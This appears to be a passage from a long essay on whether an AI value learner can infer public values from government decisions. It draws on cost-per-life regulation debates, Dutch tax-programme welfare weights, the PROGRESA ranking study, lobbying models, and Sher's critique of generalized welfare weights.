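A learner would want data on such measures, because rejecting a measure sets an upper limit on the society's valuation, but it would be a mistake to treat them as adopted. Tengs told a Senate committee that the misallocation study had assumed zero implementation for only 20 of the 185 measures. Agencies had never implemented 79 of the environmental measures, so the study must have treated at least 59 of those as partly in use.

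Tengs (2002), in *A Response to Lisa Heinzerling's Article*, replies on this point that, according to the experts she had consulted, some firms used these controls voluntarily. Heinzerling (2002), in *Reply to Dr. Tengs' Response*, doubts that firms would spend millions of dollars per life without being made to, and says that neither Tengs nor Graham would tell her which measures they had counted or to what extent.

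Heinzerling was criticising the figure of 60,000 lives, but the criticism applies equally to whether the government was consistent. If the researchers recorded costly rejected rules as partly adopted, they would have weakened any link between cost and adoption in their data. Their finding of no relationship is therefore weaker evidence of incoherence than it looks.

Estimates for a single measure also vary. The 1995 study lists arsenic controls at glass plants twice, at $2.3 million and $51 million per life-year, because two analysts had studied them. A learner that took both entries at face value could mistake the analysts' disagreement for a contradiction in government policy.

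Heinzerling (1998), in *Regulatory costs of mythic proportions*, found that the costs per life in Morrall's table were sometimes 1,000 times higher than the agencies' own estimates implied. Morrall had replaced some risk estimates with lower ones and discounted future lives by 10% a year. At that rate, a death prevented 37 years from now counts for about 3% of a death prevented today. OSHA's rule on arsenic in workplaces was expected to save 11.7 lives a year, which discounting reduced to about 0.35. Heinzerling calculates that without these adjustments, all but two of the 44 rules cost less than $5 million per life.

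In *Saving Lives*, Morrall (2003) replied that most of the specific criticism rested on misrepresentations and mistakes. He also published an updated list of 76 rules, all of which the government had issued, so the complaint about unadopted rules does not apply to it. Cost-effectiveness again varied widely. But an issued rule shows only the minimum value the government placed on saving a life, so a list of issued rules can reveal waste but not a contradiction.

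The dispute over discounting is partly about values. Morrall argued that anyone who discounts costs but not lives must prefer a rule that saves 100 people in ten years to an equally expensive one that saves 99 people now, which he thought absurd. *Why we should discount the views of those who discount discounting* (Donohue, 1999) also defended discounting against Heinzerling, who replies that lives can't earn interest in a bank, and that someone who dies of cancer in 30 years loses a whole life, not a fraction of one.

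A learner can't infer how much a society values a life from its regulations without assuming a discount rate. Suppose a rule costs $10 million today and prevents one death in 30 years. The cost per life saved is $10 million without discounting, $43 million at a discount rate of 5% a year and $174 million at 10%. A society that adopts the rule may value a life at $10 million whenever the death would occur, or it may value a life today at $174 million and discount future lives at 10% a year. If the learner used only the final column of Morrall's table, it would mistake his discount rate for the public's.

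Morrall's other adjustment, lowering the agencies' estimates of risk, is easier to judge. His estimates may well be more accurate, which would make them better for deciding which rules to keep. But to infer what officials valued, a learner still needs the forecasts those officials acted on.

Better data could shrink the inconsistency without removing it. Even if nearly every rule cost less than $5 million per life saved, adopting one rule at $4 million and rejecting another at $1 million would still be inconsistent.

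### Values the tables omit

The tables also leave out much of what regulations do. Controls on toxins prevent nonfatal illnesses and protect rivers and wildlife. Suppose a rule costs $90 million, saves 10 lives and protects a fishery that the public values at $80 million. It appears in a table at $9 million per life, but officials who counted the fishery's value were paying only $1 million per life.

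Morrall did account for some other benefits, by subtracting those with a money value from the cost and counting 50 avoided hospital stays as one avoided death. This was reasonable, but the figure of 50 also reflects a value judgement, which he based on studies of individuals' willingness to pay.

People may also dread a slow death from cancer more than a sudden one in a car crash, and object more to risks that others impose on them than to risks they accept. Reason's *The Price of Life* (1994) describes a study that put the cost per life saved at $49 million for the EPA's asbestos ban and $51.5 million for 19 pesticide rules. The article contrasts these sums with the smaller amounts that workers demand for handling hazardous substances voluntarily. The gap could reflect waste at the EPA, but it could also reflect the fact that the workers had agreed to the risk and were paid for it, unlike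 people who breathed asbestos fibres or ate pesticide residues.

Fairness even affects the choice of unit for comparing spending. Suppose one programme saves ten people aged 80, who each have 8 years left, and another saves ten small children, who each have 75. Each programme costs $40 million. A government that funds both pays $4 million per life in each case, but it pays $500,000 per life-year for the first and about $53,000 for the second. If it values every life equally, its choices are consistent, even though they look erratic when measured per life-year.

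Tengs defended counting life-years by arguing that five extra years count the same for an old person as for a young one. Heinzerling replied that the people who can gain only five years are mostly old or sick, so the method still ranks them lower. Tengs's arithmetic is correct, but Heinzerling is right that choosing between lives and life-years isn't a scientific decision. An AI learning a society's values would have to find out which of the two that society cares about.

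If omitted values explain the inconsistent regulation, the society may have a stable valuation with several parts. To learn it, the learner needs a reward function with a separate weight for each part, and enough decisions to estimate all the weights.

### Different choosers

Different institutions make these decisions under different laws. The Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook on Policy* notes that agencies' statutes often prevent them from considering costs at all. If Congress tells one agency to reduce a danger as far as technology allows and another to weigh costs against benefits, their combined record will look incoherent even if both follow their instructions. Heinzerling found that 81 of the 90 environmental measures fell under two provisions of federal law, so the data on toxins may reflect those provisions more than the country's view of toxins.

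The asbestos ban shows how hard it can be to say who decided. At hearings on the EPA's asbestos rules, a senior EPA official called $1 million per life saved "in essence an arbitrary figure", according to ACUS. The agency later issued the ban, which cost $49 million per life saved on the estimate above, but a federal court overturned it, partly because the judges disagreed with the agency's analysis of costs and benefits. The ban implies that society values saving a life at $49 million or more if the EPA's decision represents its values, but probably at no more than that if the court's does.

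A single legislature can make inconsistent choices even when every member has consistent preferences. Suppose three legislators can fund only one project at a time. The first ranks cancer screening above school-bus seat belts and seat belts above a flood wall. The second ranks seat belts above the flood wall and the flood wall above screening. The third ranks the flood wall above screening and screening above seat belts. By two votes to one, screening beats seat belts, seat belts beat the flood wall, and the flood wall beats screening. These votes violate the consistency condition for revealed preference.

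If this is the right explanation, the learner should estimate each chooser's values separately. It then needs a way to combine them, which the record doesn't supply. It also can't assume that each institution's values are the public's, since interest groups may influence some agencies more than others.

### What a learner does with real incoherence

Suppose none of these explanations applies. One agency, acting under one statute and with accurate forecasts, considers two rules that would each save 10 lives and have no other benefits. It adopts the rule that costs $9 million per life saved and rejects the one that costs $1 million. The first decision implies that a life is worth at least $9 million, and the second implies that it is worth at most $1 million, so no single value fits both.

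A learner that uses the noisy-choice formula will produce a value anyway. Let v be the value of a life in millions of dollars. The reward for adopting the first rule is 10v − 90, the reward for adopting the second is 10v − 10, and the reward for rejecting either is zero. The learner looks for the v that makes the two observed decisions most likely:

P(adopt the first) × P(reject the second) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(10v − 90))) × 1/(1 + exp(β(10v − 10)))

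A higher v makes the adoption more likely and the rejection less likely. The two effects balance halfway between $1 million and $9 million, so the best estimate of v is $5 million for any fixed β above zero.

| Assumed rationality β | Best estimate of v | Probability of both decisions at that estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $5 million | 1.4% |
| 0.01 | $5 million | 16% |
| 0 | Any value | 25% |

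If the $5 million estimate were right, the government should have rejected the first rule and adopted the second, so it got both decisions wrong. A valuation of $10 million would make only one of them a mistake. The learner still estimates $5 million because the noisy-choice formula assigns a lower probability to one very large mistake than to two moderate ones.

More data of the same kind makes this worse, because the learner's estimate narrows around a value that never guided anyone. If the agency repeated the pair of decisions 100 times, a learner with β fixed at 0.05 would estimate the value of a life at between about $4.1 million and $5.9 million, with 95% confidence.

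If the learner can also estimate β, the best fit is β = 0, because the last column of the table rises as β falls. A β of 0 means that the agency chose at random. The formula then no longer depends on v and every valuation fits equally well, so under this model these decisions contain no information about how much the agency values a life.

This is a good reason for a designer not to fix β by hand. The result also depends on the other decisions in the learner's data. If the agency made 50 sensible decisions and one strange pair, the fitted β would be well above zero and the learner would treat the strange pair as mistakes, as a human observer probably would.

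### Explaining too much

A designer can always avoid this result by adding more values to the model. Suppose the $9 million rule concerned cancer and the $1 million rule concerned road crashes. If the society values any life at $500,000 and adds $10 million for preventing a death from cancer, both decisions make sense. The first rule then costs $90 million and has benefits worth $105 million, while the second costs $10 million and has benefits worth $5 million.

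That might be true, because people do seem to dread cancer. But if the government had adopted a costly road rule and rejected a cheap cancer rule, the learner could have explained that equally well by assigning the extra $10 million to road deaths instead.

The same method works for records of any length. Each rule can be described by a list of attributes, such as its cost, the lives it saves, the kind of death and the age of the victims. If there are as many attributes as rules, and no attribute is a weighted sum of the others, some set of weights will give every adopted rule a value of exactly +1 and every rejected rule exactly −1. Such weights exist for the same reason that two independent equations in two unknowns always have a solution.

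For the 34 decided rules in Morrall's table, there are about 17 billion possible patterns of adoption and rejection. A model with 34 independent attributes can fit all of them perfectly, so its perfect fit to the actual pattern is no evidence that it has found anyone's values. (On Morrall's figures, a single valuation happens to fit too, which is much more impressive.)

The usual safeguard is to fit the model to some decisions and test whether it predicts others. Researchers can also choose the attributes before looking at the record, or check them against other evidence. If surveys showed that people would pay more to avoid cancer than an equally likely car crash, there would be a reason to include a weight for dread besides improving the model's fit. But these checks need many comparable decisions, and a government makes few major safety rules a year.

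### A valuation that changes with the government

A society's valuation might also be coherent at any one time but change over the years. The Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings* (2026) reports that Republican and Democratic administrations have used different estimates of the value of a life since the EPA was created. Human Rights Watch's *US Will Stop Considering Pollution's Cost to Health* (2026) adds that the agency had never completely stopped calculating such values before its January 2026 decision on fine particles and ozone.

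The change appeared in the analysis for a rule on power-plant turbines (KIOS, *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits*, 2026). The EPA continued to count the costs to industry. It called its earlier practice an error but insisted that it still considered the effects on health (Hirji, *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*, 2026).

Until then, the agency had valued a life at roughly $11.7 million, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* (2026). A learner that recorded the missing figure as zero would conclude that the value of an American life had dropped to nothing within a week. The EPA pointed out that the previous administration had also not assigned a money value to many pollutants, and that nobody had accused it of abandoning public health. But Joseph Goffman, who ran the EPA's air office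 under President Biden, told Hirji that an agency unsure of its estimate could publish a range instead. The legal scholar Richard Revesz told KIOS that benefits without a dollar figure are easier to ignore.

The agency's next decisions are better evidence than what it publishes. In 2024 the EPA tightened its limit on fine particles, predicting that this would prevent up to 4,500 early deaths by 2032, with up to $46 billion in net benefits and up to $77 in benefits for each dollar spent. Those figures imply a cost of about $600 million, or roughly $130,000 for each death prevented. A government that believed those estimates and still abandoned the rule would be valuing a life at no more than about $130,000, far below $11.7 million.

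The Trump administration has been trying to abandon the rule. It says the estimates are misleading, and it argued in court in November 2025 that the previous administration had skipped steps that Congress requires. Repeal alone would not show whether the administration values lives less than its predecessor did, expects fewer deaths from the pollution, or reads the statute differently.

Other Americans still put a price on dirty air. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026) estimates that repealing standards for cars and power plants would cause about $780 billion in harm from extra air pollution. It seems unlikely that the public's wish to avoid lung disease changed much between one administration and the next. A learner that always followed the latest official figure would be tracking election results rather than public values. One that averaged over decades would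 do better if public values are stable, but it would respond slowly if they changed.

### Whether a society can have values at all

A society has no collective brain in which to store a figure for the value of a life, so it isn't obvious what a learner could be right or wrong about. One answer comes from interpretivism, a view of the mind associated with the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. On this view, someone has certain beliefs and desires if ascribing them is the best way to predict and make sense of what they do.

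Dennett's example is a chess computer. A player who knows nothing about its circuits can predict its moves quite well by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. For Dennett, if this strategy works reliably, there is no further question about whether the machine really wants to win. In later work he compared beliefs and desires to patterns in data. A pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data than a list of every item.

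Davidson argued that to understand a stranger whose language we don't know, we have to assume that most of their beliefs are true and that their attitudes mostly fit together. He called this the principle of charity. If someone's behaviour made no sense on any interpretation, we would have no grounds for ascribing any beliefs or desires to them, even unusual ones.

Other philosophers, notably Deborah Tollefsen, have applied this approach to organisations. If assuming that an airline wants to dominate the Denver route lets us predict which airport slots it will bid for and which fares it will cut, then the airline does want to dominate the route, even if no individual employee cares about Denver. By the same test, a society values a life at $10 million if ascribing that value to it lets us predict and make sense of the safety rules it adopts.

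The American record doesn't clearly pass this test for any single figure. A value of about $137 million sorts all the decided rules in Morrall's table correctly, but it also implies that the United States would buy almost every safety measure on offer, which it doesn't. On Tengs's figures, cost per life-year doesn't predict adoption at all, although doubts about her implementation data make it hard to know how seriously to take this.

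Less precise descriptions of what American regulators value fit their behaviour better. They seem to want to prevent deaths, but to become reluctant when, on Morrall's figures, the cost reaches hundreds of millions of dollars per life. They also seem to regard some inconsistencies as errors. Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan all ordered agencies to state the costs and benefits of their rules, and Morrall compiled his table while working in the office that reviewed new proposals. A government that sets up an office to compare its decisions probably wants some consistency, even if it hasn't achieved it.

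Interpretivism also helps guard against explaining too much. An interpreter guided only by charity would be inclined to invent a new value for every odd decision. But a theory that uses 34 values to explain 34 decisions is no shorter than the list of decisions, so by Dennett's standard it doesn't describe a pattern.

Interpretivism is less helpful when two short theories fit equally well. Americans may think a death from toxic pollution is worse than a death on the road, or they may think the two are equally bad and Congress happened to write stricter laws about toxins. Both theories predict that the EPA's next toxin rule will be expensive. Davidson accepted that more than one interpretation may fit everything a person does, and he didn't think this mattered much. It matters a good deal to an AI system's designer, because a system acting on the first theory would spend more on preventing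 toxic deaths even where no statute required it. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof suggests that preferring the simpler theory won't reliably settle such cases.

A learner trained on this record could still be somewhat useful to a regulator. It could warn officials that a rule costing $500 million per life would be far outside what American agencies have usually accepted, even on Morrall's figures. If they asked whether to draw the line at $8 million or $12 million, it should tell them that the record doesn't provide an answer.

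## Can a learner separate public values from political power?

A government could be perfectly consistent and still act on the values of whoever had the most influence over it. For each group in the population, a learner that sees only the government's budget observes roughly

apparent weight = public value × political influence

Suppose a budget treats an extra euro for a middle-income family as worth 20% more than an extra euro for a poor family. The same budget could result if the public values the two equally and middle-income families have 20% more influence, or if the public values the poor family's euro 50% more and middle-income families have 80% more influence.

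A learner has a better chance of separating public values from political power by studying taxes than by studying safety rules. A tax schedule shows how a government treats people at every income, and economists have measured fairly well how people respond to it.

### Working backwards from a tax schedule

Economists who study optimal taxation usually start with welfare weights and calculate the best tax schedule. The inverse optimal-tax method, which François Bourguignon and Amedeo Spadaro pioneered, instead assumes that a government's schedule is already the best by the government's own standards, and solves for the weights that would make it so.

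The welfare weight at a given income is the value, in euros of public money, of giving one more euro to someone who earns that income. If the tax schedule is optimal, that value must equal the cost of delivering the euro. Otherwise the government could do better by giving that person more or less.

Cutting people's taxes by €1 rarely costs the government exactly €1, because people change how much they earn. To cut taxes only for people who earn about €30,000, a government has to lower the marginal rate (the tax on the next euro earned) just below that income and raise it again just above. People just below €30,000 then earn a little more, and people just above it earn a little less. If the government loses more revenue from the second group's response than it gains from the first's, each €1 tax cut costs more than €1, and a government that has chosen its tax schedule well must value giving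 these people €1 at more than €1.

Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman (2017), in *Revealed social preferences of Dutch political parties*, derive this formula for the weight g at income z:

g(z) = 1 + (1/f(z)) × dD(z)/dz + η(z) × T′(z)/(1 − T′(z)) − κ(z) × t(z)/(1 − t(z))

D(z) = e(z) × T′(z)/(1 − T′(z)) × z × f(z)

Here f(z) is the density of earners at income z, T′ is the marginal tax rate, and e measures how strongly earnings respond to that rate. D is the economic loss from discouraging work at income z, so the term in dD/dz is positive where this loss grows with income. That term captures the difference between people just above and just below the threshold.

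The term in η raises the cost of the euro, because people who receive money tend to work less and so pay less tax. The last term lowers it, because new workers pay tax. In that term, t is the participation tax rate, which is the share of their pay that people lose to taxes and forgone benefits when they take a job, and κ measures how many people take jobs when that share falls. In a country without redistributive taxes, all these terms are zero and everyone has a weight of one.

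In the Dutch data the terms in η and κ hardly matter. Without them, and with e constant, the formula becomes

g(z) = 1 + h(z) × e × T′(z)/(1 − T′(z)) + e × z × T″(z)/(1 − T′(z))²

where h is the percentage change in z × f(z), the earnings at stake, when income rises by 1%, and T″ is how quickly the marginal rate is rising. Suppose the marginal rate is a flat 50% and e is 0.25. At a low income, where each step up the scale brings in more earners, h might be 1, which gives a weight of 1.25. At a high income, where earners quickly thin out, h might be −3, which gives a weight of 0.25. The tax rate is the same at both incomes, but one weight is five times the other. The difference comes entirely from the distribution of earners, and it says something about the government's values only if the government took that distribution into account.

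### What the Dutch parties' programmes implied

Jacobs and colleagues were, as far as they knew, the first to apply the method to the programmes of political parties. Dutch parties are unusually suitable because, since 1986, they have voluntarily sent detailed tax and spending plans to the CPB, a non-partisan institute that publishes an analysis of them before each national election. The plans also matter after the vote, because 92% of the measures in the 2012–2017 coalition agreement had already appeared in election programmes.

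The study covers four parties' 2002 election plans: the Socialist Party on the left, the centre-left Labour Party, the centre-right Christian Democrats, and the right-wing VVD. Jacobs and colleagues combined each party's proposals with earnings data on 29,229 employees. They took their estimates of how people respond to taxes from the CPB, so the parties had the same estimates when they wrote their plans.

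All four parties gave more weight to the poor than to the rich, and the gap was larger for the left-wing parties. But every party gave the most weight to people on middle incomes. In the existing tax system, the weights rose from the lowest earners to about the 25th percentile, stayed level until about the median, and then fell sharply.

At the top, the weights were close to zero or slightly negative. With the study's central estimates, the formula for the highest earners reduces to roughly

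g = 1 − 0.74 × T′/(1 − T′)

A top rate of 50% gives a weight of 0.26. The weight reaches zero at about 57.5%, because any higher rate would discourage so much work that the government would lose revenue. A top rate of 60% gives a weight of −0.11. Taken literally, a negative weight means a party would give up public money to make the rich poorer.

The programmes also differed surprisingly little from the existing system, given how much the parties had claimed to disagree during the campaign. Jacobs and colleagues found that the variance of the weights changed by 2 to 3% for Labour and the VVD, 5% for the Christian Democrats and 14% for the Socialists.

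Some of the inferred weights are implausible as values. The Socialists planned to halve a child subsidy at an income of €45,000 and withdraw it at €90,000. The second cut-off produces a spike in the weights, as if the party cared far more about families just below €90,000 than those just above it. It seems much more likely that someone chose €90,000 because it is a round number.

### Political weights and their rival explanations

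Jacobs and colleagues call their results "political weights" instead of welfare weights, although the mathematics is identical. A party's tax plan reflects whom the party cares about, but also whose votes it needs and which parties it hopes to govern with. The weights combine all of these motives.

Several theories of politics predict a curve that peaks at middle incomes. In median voter models, parties compete for voters in the centre of the income distribution, where Dutch earners are most numerous. In one version, a candidate with a middle income takes as much as possible from people richer and poorer than she is. Director's law predicts that middle-income groups will form a stable coalition at the expense of both rich and poor.

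The similarity between the parties needs a different explanation. Dutch parties have to form coalitions after an election, so they have little reason to propose something their future partners would reject. Middle-income groups that benefit from the present system may also be organised well enough to block reform.

There are non-political explanations too. Voters may want low marginal rates for low earners because they think work gives people dignity. The method would then underestimate how much voters care about the poor. Jacobs and colleagues also consider whether middle earners give up more to work, for instance because they have children. They think this is unlikely, because the weights have the same shape for single people, parents and couples. The high top rates may be meant to stop executives from enriching themselves at others' expense, but executive pay in the Netherlands is fairly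 low by international standards.

The political explanations seem the most plausible, but the tax schedules can't confirm them. Perhaps the parties made similar proposals because coalition politics forced them to, or perhaps most Dutch people were content with the system they had. It is also possible that nobody was optimising anything. Dutch marginal rates were especially high at incomes of around €30,000 because the government phased out rent and child subsidies there. If different ministries had set those thresholds separately, the method would still have produced a smooth curve of weights.

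Even if median voter theory is correct, it isn't obvious that the tax system distorts public values. Middle-income voters may sincerely believe that people like them deserve the most help. Or they may vote for their own interests while agreeing, when asked what would be fair, that the poor should come first. In that case the tax system reflects their votes rather than their values, and only evidence from outside the tax system could reveal the difference.

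### Benefit and favour in a Mexican welfare programme

A group may also get priority because it benefits more, even if no one values it more highly or gives in to its influence. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) try to resolve this ambiguity for PROGRESA, a Mexican anti-poverty programme that began in 1997. PROGRESA paid poor households about $20 a month on average if they went to regular doctor's appointments, sent their children to school, or both. Officials used a poverty score to rank the households in each poor village, and indigenous households tended to rank higher than others.

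Björkegren and colleagues write the value of including a household as

ΔS = w × (b₀ + b₁ × change in consumption + b₂ × change in sickness + b₃ × change in missed school)

The welfare weight, w, depends on the household's income and size, whether it is indigenous, and the age and education of its head. The coefficients b₁, b₂ and b₃ measure the value the policy assigns to each change, and b₀ is the value of giving a household the money, however the household uses it.

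Björkegren and colleagues used the government's built-in trial of the programme to estimate how much different households benefited. Officials enrolled 320 randomly chosen villages in the summer of 1998 and made another 186 wait until 2000. By November 1999, the payments had raised household consumption by about 16% and reduced sickness among young children, but they had little average effect on missed school. Consumption rose significantly more in Indigenous households. These estimates come from ordinary regression. Causal forests, a machine-learning method for finding groups that respond differently, gave similar results.

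Björkegren and colleagues then estimated the welfare weights from the ranking, using the noisy-choice formula used in inverse reinforcement learning. The formula treats the ranking as if officials filled the list from the top, one household at a time. The chance that a household comes next is its exp(ΔS) divided by the sum of exp(ΔS) over every household not yet on the list. If three households remain, with ΔS values of 2, 1 and 0, the first has a 67% chance of coming next. The researchers looked for the weights and coefficients that made the actual order of 7,767 households most likely.

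This requires assuming that some household characteristics do not affect welfare weights. If every characteristic could affect a household's weight, the weights alone could explain any ranking and the benefits would be irrelevant, just as 34 attributes could explain any pattern of 34 safety rules. Björkegren and colleagues therefore assume that some details, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 in a household, affect how much the household benefits but not how much weight its welfare receives. That is reasonable, though it could fail if officials used the make-up of a household as a sign of need.

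The poverty score gave indigenous households 0.606 more priority on a logarithmic scale, or about 83%. But once the model accounted for how much they benefited, their implied welfare weight was about 16% lower than that of other households. Weighting everyone equally would have raised their extra priority from 0.606 to 1.99.

The sign of this result depends on modelling choices. The main model measures consumption in logarithms, so a given number of pesos counts for more in a household that consumes less. When Björkegren and colleagues counted every peso equally, the implied weight on indigenous households became positive, but relative to the other weights it was still much smaller than the ranking suggests. The same happened when they used only whether each household was eligible instead of its full rank. It is safer to conclude that much of the apparent favour towards indigenous households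 reflected a difference in how much households benefited.

### Comparing a policy with what residents say

Björkegren and colleagues also have survey evidence about values, separate from the policy. In 2023 they asked 429 Mexican residents to choose between different kinds of household that might receive help, and worked out the welfare weights that the typical answers implied. They also applied their method to a poverty score that the government introduced in 2003. The table shows how each characteristic changes the logarithm of a household's weight, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

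| Characteristic | 1999 score | 2003 score | Residents, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous | −0.174 (−0.225 to −0.042) | 0.062 (0.005 to 0.196) | 0.065 (0.057 to 0.072) |
| Income (logarithm) | −0.190 (−0.234 to −0.138) | −0.072 (−0.109 to −0.039) | −0.071 (−0.270 to 0.129) |
| Each extra household member | 0.104 (0.082 to 0.118) | 0.086 (0.075 to 0.096) | 0.015 (−0.018 to 0.048) |
| Head finished middle school | −0.727 (−0.944 to −0.502) | −0.416 (−0.580 to −0.300) | −0.065 (−0.099 to −0.030) |

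Unlike the 1999 score, the 2003 score closely matches what residents said they wanted for indigenous households. The 2003 score also looks closer on income, but the survey's interval is wide enough to include the 1999 estimate too. Both scores favoured households with less educated heads far more than residents did.

Björkegren and colleagues describe the original policy as broadly similar to residents' preferences, which is fair for the direction of most of the weights but less so for their size. The survey also took place more than 20 years after the policies, and Mexicans' preferences may have changed since.

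The survey also helps show whether the programme overrode what families wanted. A household that already divides its money as it thinks best gains almost nothing from moving a peso between food and savings. Under a policy that fully reflected the household's values, the extra money would therefore matter, but how the household spent it would not. The 1999 ranking, however, fits best if the policy gave more weight to increases in consumption than households did. Residents also supported some paternalism, especially for children's health, so this extra weight may not be a political distortion, even though a learner might interpret it as officials imposing their own views.

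### False beliefs that look like values

Björkegren and colleagues used the programme's measured effects, but officials had to act on the effects they expected. Suppose officials value all households equally and believe that a payment is worth 10 units of welfare to any of them. They would then give indigenous households no special priority. If the payment is in fact worth 15 units to an indigenous household, a learner with accurate data can explain this lack of priority only by giving indigenous households a weight of 10/15, or 0.67. It would mistake the officials' ignorance of the payment's effects for prejudice against indigenous households.

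Something like this could easily have happened with PROGRESA. Officials started enrolling households in the summer of 1998, more than a year before the survey that measured the effects. They had designed the score to predict which households were poor, not how much each would benefit. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that policymakers may have held different beliefs, and suggest that officials who disliked the implied weights could then change the policy. The method is therefore valuable as an audit, but a learner that treated the same weights as the public's values would repeat the officials' mistake in new decisions.

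The Dutch results have the same weakness. If high earners were half as responsive to tax as the CPB thought, the 0.74 in the formula for top earners would fall to 0.37, and the top rate of 57.5% would imply a weight of 0.5 instead of zero. A left-wing party that believed this might value the rich half as much as the average person, yet the method would still give them a weight of zero. Jacobs and colleagues find that the negative weights at the top disappear when they assume weaker responses. The peak in the middle remains, so different beliefs about how people respond to tax probably don't explain it.

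### Interest groups in pesticide decisions

A learner could try to measure influence directly by recording who tried to affect each decision. The economist Maureen Cropper and four co-authors did this in 1992 for the EPA's reviews of cancer-causing pesticides between 1975 and 1989. For each use of a pesticide, they recorded the health risks, the economic benefits, whether the agency banned it, and which groups commented.

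The agency weighed costs against benefits. It was more likely to ban riskier uses and less likely to ban profitable ones, and its decisions implied a value of about $35 million for each case of cancer prevented among the people who applied the pesticides. A ban was also less likely when growers' organisations commented and more likely when environmental groups did.

A model that includes the comments is better than one that leaves them out. Suppose growers comment mainly when a proposed ban would be expensive, and the agency usually gives way to them. A learner given only data on costs and risks will infer that the agency cares a great deal about costs. If the data also include expensive bans that growers didn't comment on, the learner can check whether the agency was equally reluctant to impose those. Without such cases, it can't distinguish concern about cost from deference to growers.

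Even so, a comment's effect can reflect useful information as well as political power. Growers may tell the agency that no other pesticide works on a particular crop, which a conscientious regulator would want to know. Environmental groups may comment on the uses that worry the public most, in which case their comments are partly evidence of public values. If the learner removed the whole effect of comments, it would discard this information along with the political influence.

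### Models of lobbying

Trade economists have gone further and modelled the bargain between lobbies and government. In *Protection for Sale*, published in 1994, Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman assume that a government maximises

λ × public welfare + political contributions

where λ is how much the government values a dollar of public welfare relative to a dollar of contributions. Each organised industry offers contributions that depend on the trade policy the government chooses. For a small country that can't affect world prices, the resulting tariff t on an industry's products satisfies

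t/(1 + t) = (I − α)/(λ + α) × y/ε

The variable I is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if it doesn't, and α is the share of the population that some lobby represents. The variable y is the ratio of domestic output to imports, and ε is how strongly imports respond to price. A large domestic industry has more to gain from a tariff, and a tariff does less economic damage when imports respond weakly, so both push the tariff up.

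Suppose lobbies represent half the population and y/ε is 2. If λ is 4, an industry with a lobby gets a tariff of 29%, and the government subsidises imports that compete with an industry that has no lobby. If λ is 50, the tariff is 2%. If the model is right, the difference in protection between organised and unorganised industries therefore shows how much the government values public welfare.

Pinelopi Goldberg and Giovanni Maggi estimated this model in 1999 with data on US trade barriers in 1983. They used campaign contributions to decide which industries were organised. Protection broadly followed the predicted pattern. They estimated that public welfare had about 98% of the weight in the government's objective, which corresponds to a λ of around 50.

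That result is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn values from policy, but the model can separate welfare from contributions only because it defines public welfare in advance. Welfare is the sum of everyone's income, their gains as consumers and the government's tariff revenue, with every dollar counted equally. Free trade is best for a small country under that definition, so the model attributes every tariff to lobbying. If Americans sincerely wanted to protect steel towns, and steel had a lobby, the model would count their wish as the lobby's influence.

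The assumption makes it possible to estimate influence, but only by fixing the values a value learner is supposed to discover. The learner could still use such a model by estimating λ where other evidence makes public values fairly clear, then using that estimate to correct for influence on policies where those values are unclear. This requires lobbying to work in much the same way in both cases, which is doubtful. The model also covers only organised industries that offer contributions. It would do little to explain why Dutch parties hardly change the tax system, because party financing in the Netherlands is unimportant by international standards.

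### Values that no set of welfare weights can represent

All these methods describe public values as weights on people's gains and losses, but people also care about concerns such as fairness and rights. Saez and Stantcheva (2016), in *Generalized Social Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, try to include these concerns by letting the weights depend on them directly. A libertarian, for example, might give more weight to people who have already paid more tax. A small reform is then an improvement if the weighted gains exceed the weighted losses.

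Sher (2024) proves in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies* that this approach leads to contradictions unless the weights have essentially the same structure as utilitarian ones. With any other weights, the approach ranks some tax policy above a second, the second above a third, and the third above the first.

Libertarian weights illustrate the problem. The government can tax Ann and Ben through either a fixed fee or a high rate on extra earnings. The high rate discourages work, so a person who is equally well off under both taxes pays less under the high rate. In the table, the difference is 2 units, and total revenue is always 10.

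| Policy | Ann's well-being | Ann's tax | Ben's well-being | Ben's tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 10 | 4 |
| B | 10.5 | 5.5 | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| C | 10.5 | 3.5 | 9.5 | 6.5 |
| D | 10 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

Under policy A, Ann pays more tax, so she has the higher weight. Moving half a unit from Ben to Ann is therefore an improvement, and it gives policy B. The government can then gradually switch Ann to the high rate and Ben to the fixed fee without making either of them better or worse off. This gives policy C, which is as good as B. Now Ben pays more tax and has the higher weight, so moving half a unit back to him is another improvement, and it gives policy D. Switching the two types of tax again makes nobody better or worse off and returns them to policy A, so two improvements and no losses have led back to the starting point.

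Libertarian values can still be coherent on Sher's account, because a libertarian could rank the four policies consistently, perhaps by treating high taxes as wrong in themselves. The problem comes from trying to express that ranking as weights on gains and losses. Sher suggests giving concerns such as rights a separate place in the objective, even if this sometimes means preferring a policy that leaves everyone slightly worse off.

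One possible defence of the weights is that a government needs them only for the tax policy it already has. That may be enough for an audit of a single policy, such as the studies of PROGRESA and the Dutch parties. But Sher replies that if the current policy is flawed, somebody will have to compare it with others. An AI system that learned welfare weights to recommend reforms would have to make such comparisons, and its recommendations could lead from one policy to another and eventually back to the first.

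The result also makes distortion harder to detect. If a society's views about fairness don't fit a set of welfare weights, a learner limited to such weights will be unable to explain some decisions, and might attribute them to lobbying when the public approved of them. The functions that Pardeshi and colleagues learn don't produce these cycles, because they give every option a score, but they too depend only on how well off people are and so leave rights out.

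### Data from outside the policy record

To measure a political distortion, a learner needs evidence about each of the other things that shape a policy. Randomised trials like the one in Mexico show who benefits from a policy. Forecasts that officials wrote before a decision show what they expected. A learner that had both could tell whether a strange allocation came from an unusual value or a bad forecast.

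Evidence about public values has to come from somewhere other than policy. Market spending gives more influence to people with higher incomes, so using it would replace one kind of unequal power with another. Surveys that ask people to make trade-offs are more promising. In the Mexican data, the gap between residents' weight on indigenous households and the weight implied by the 1999 score is 0.239, which means that the policy valued these households about 21% less than residents did. Treating this gap as an estimate of the distortion assumes that officials knew the true effects of the payments, that residents held the same views in 1999, and that the model is correct, and nobody can be confident of all three assumptions.

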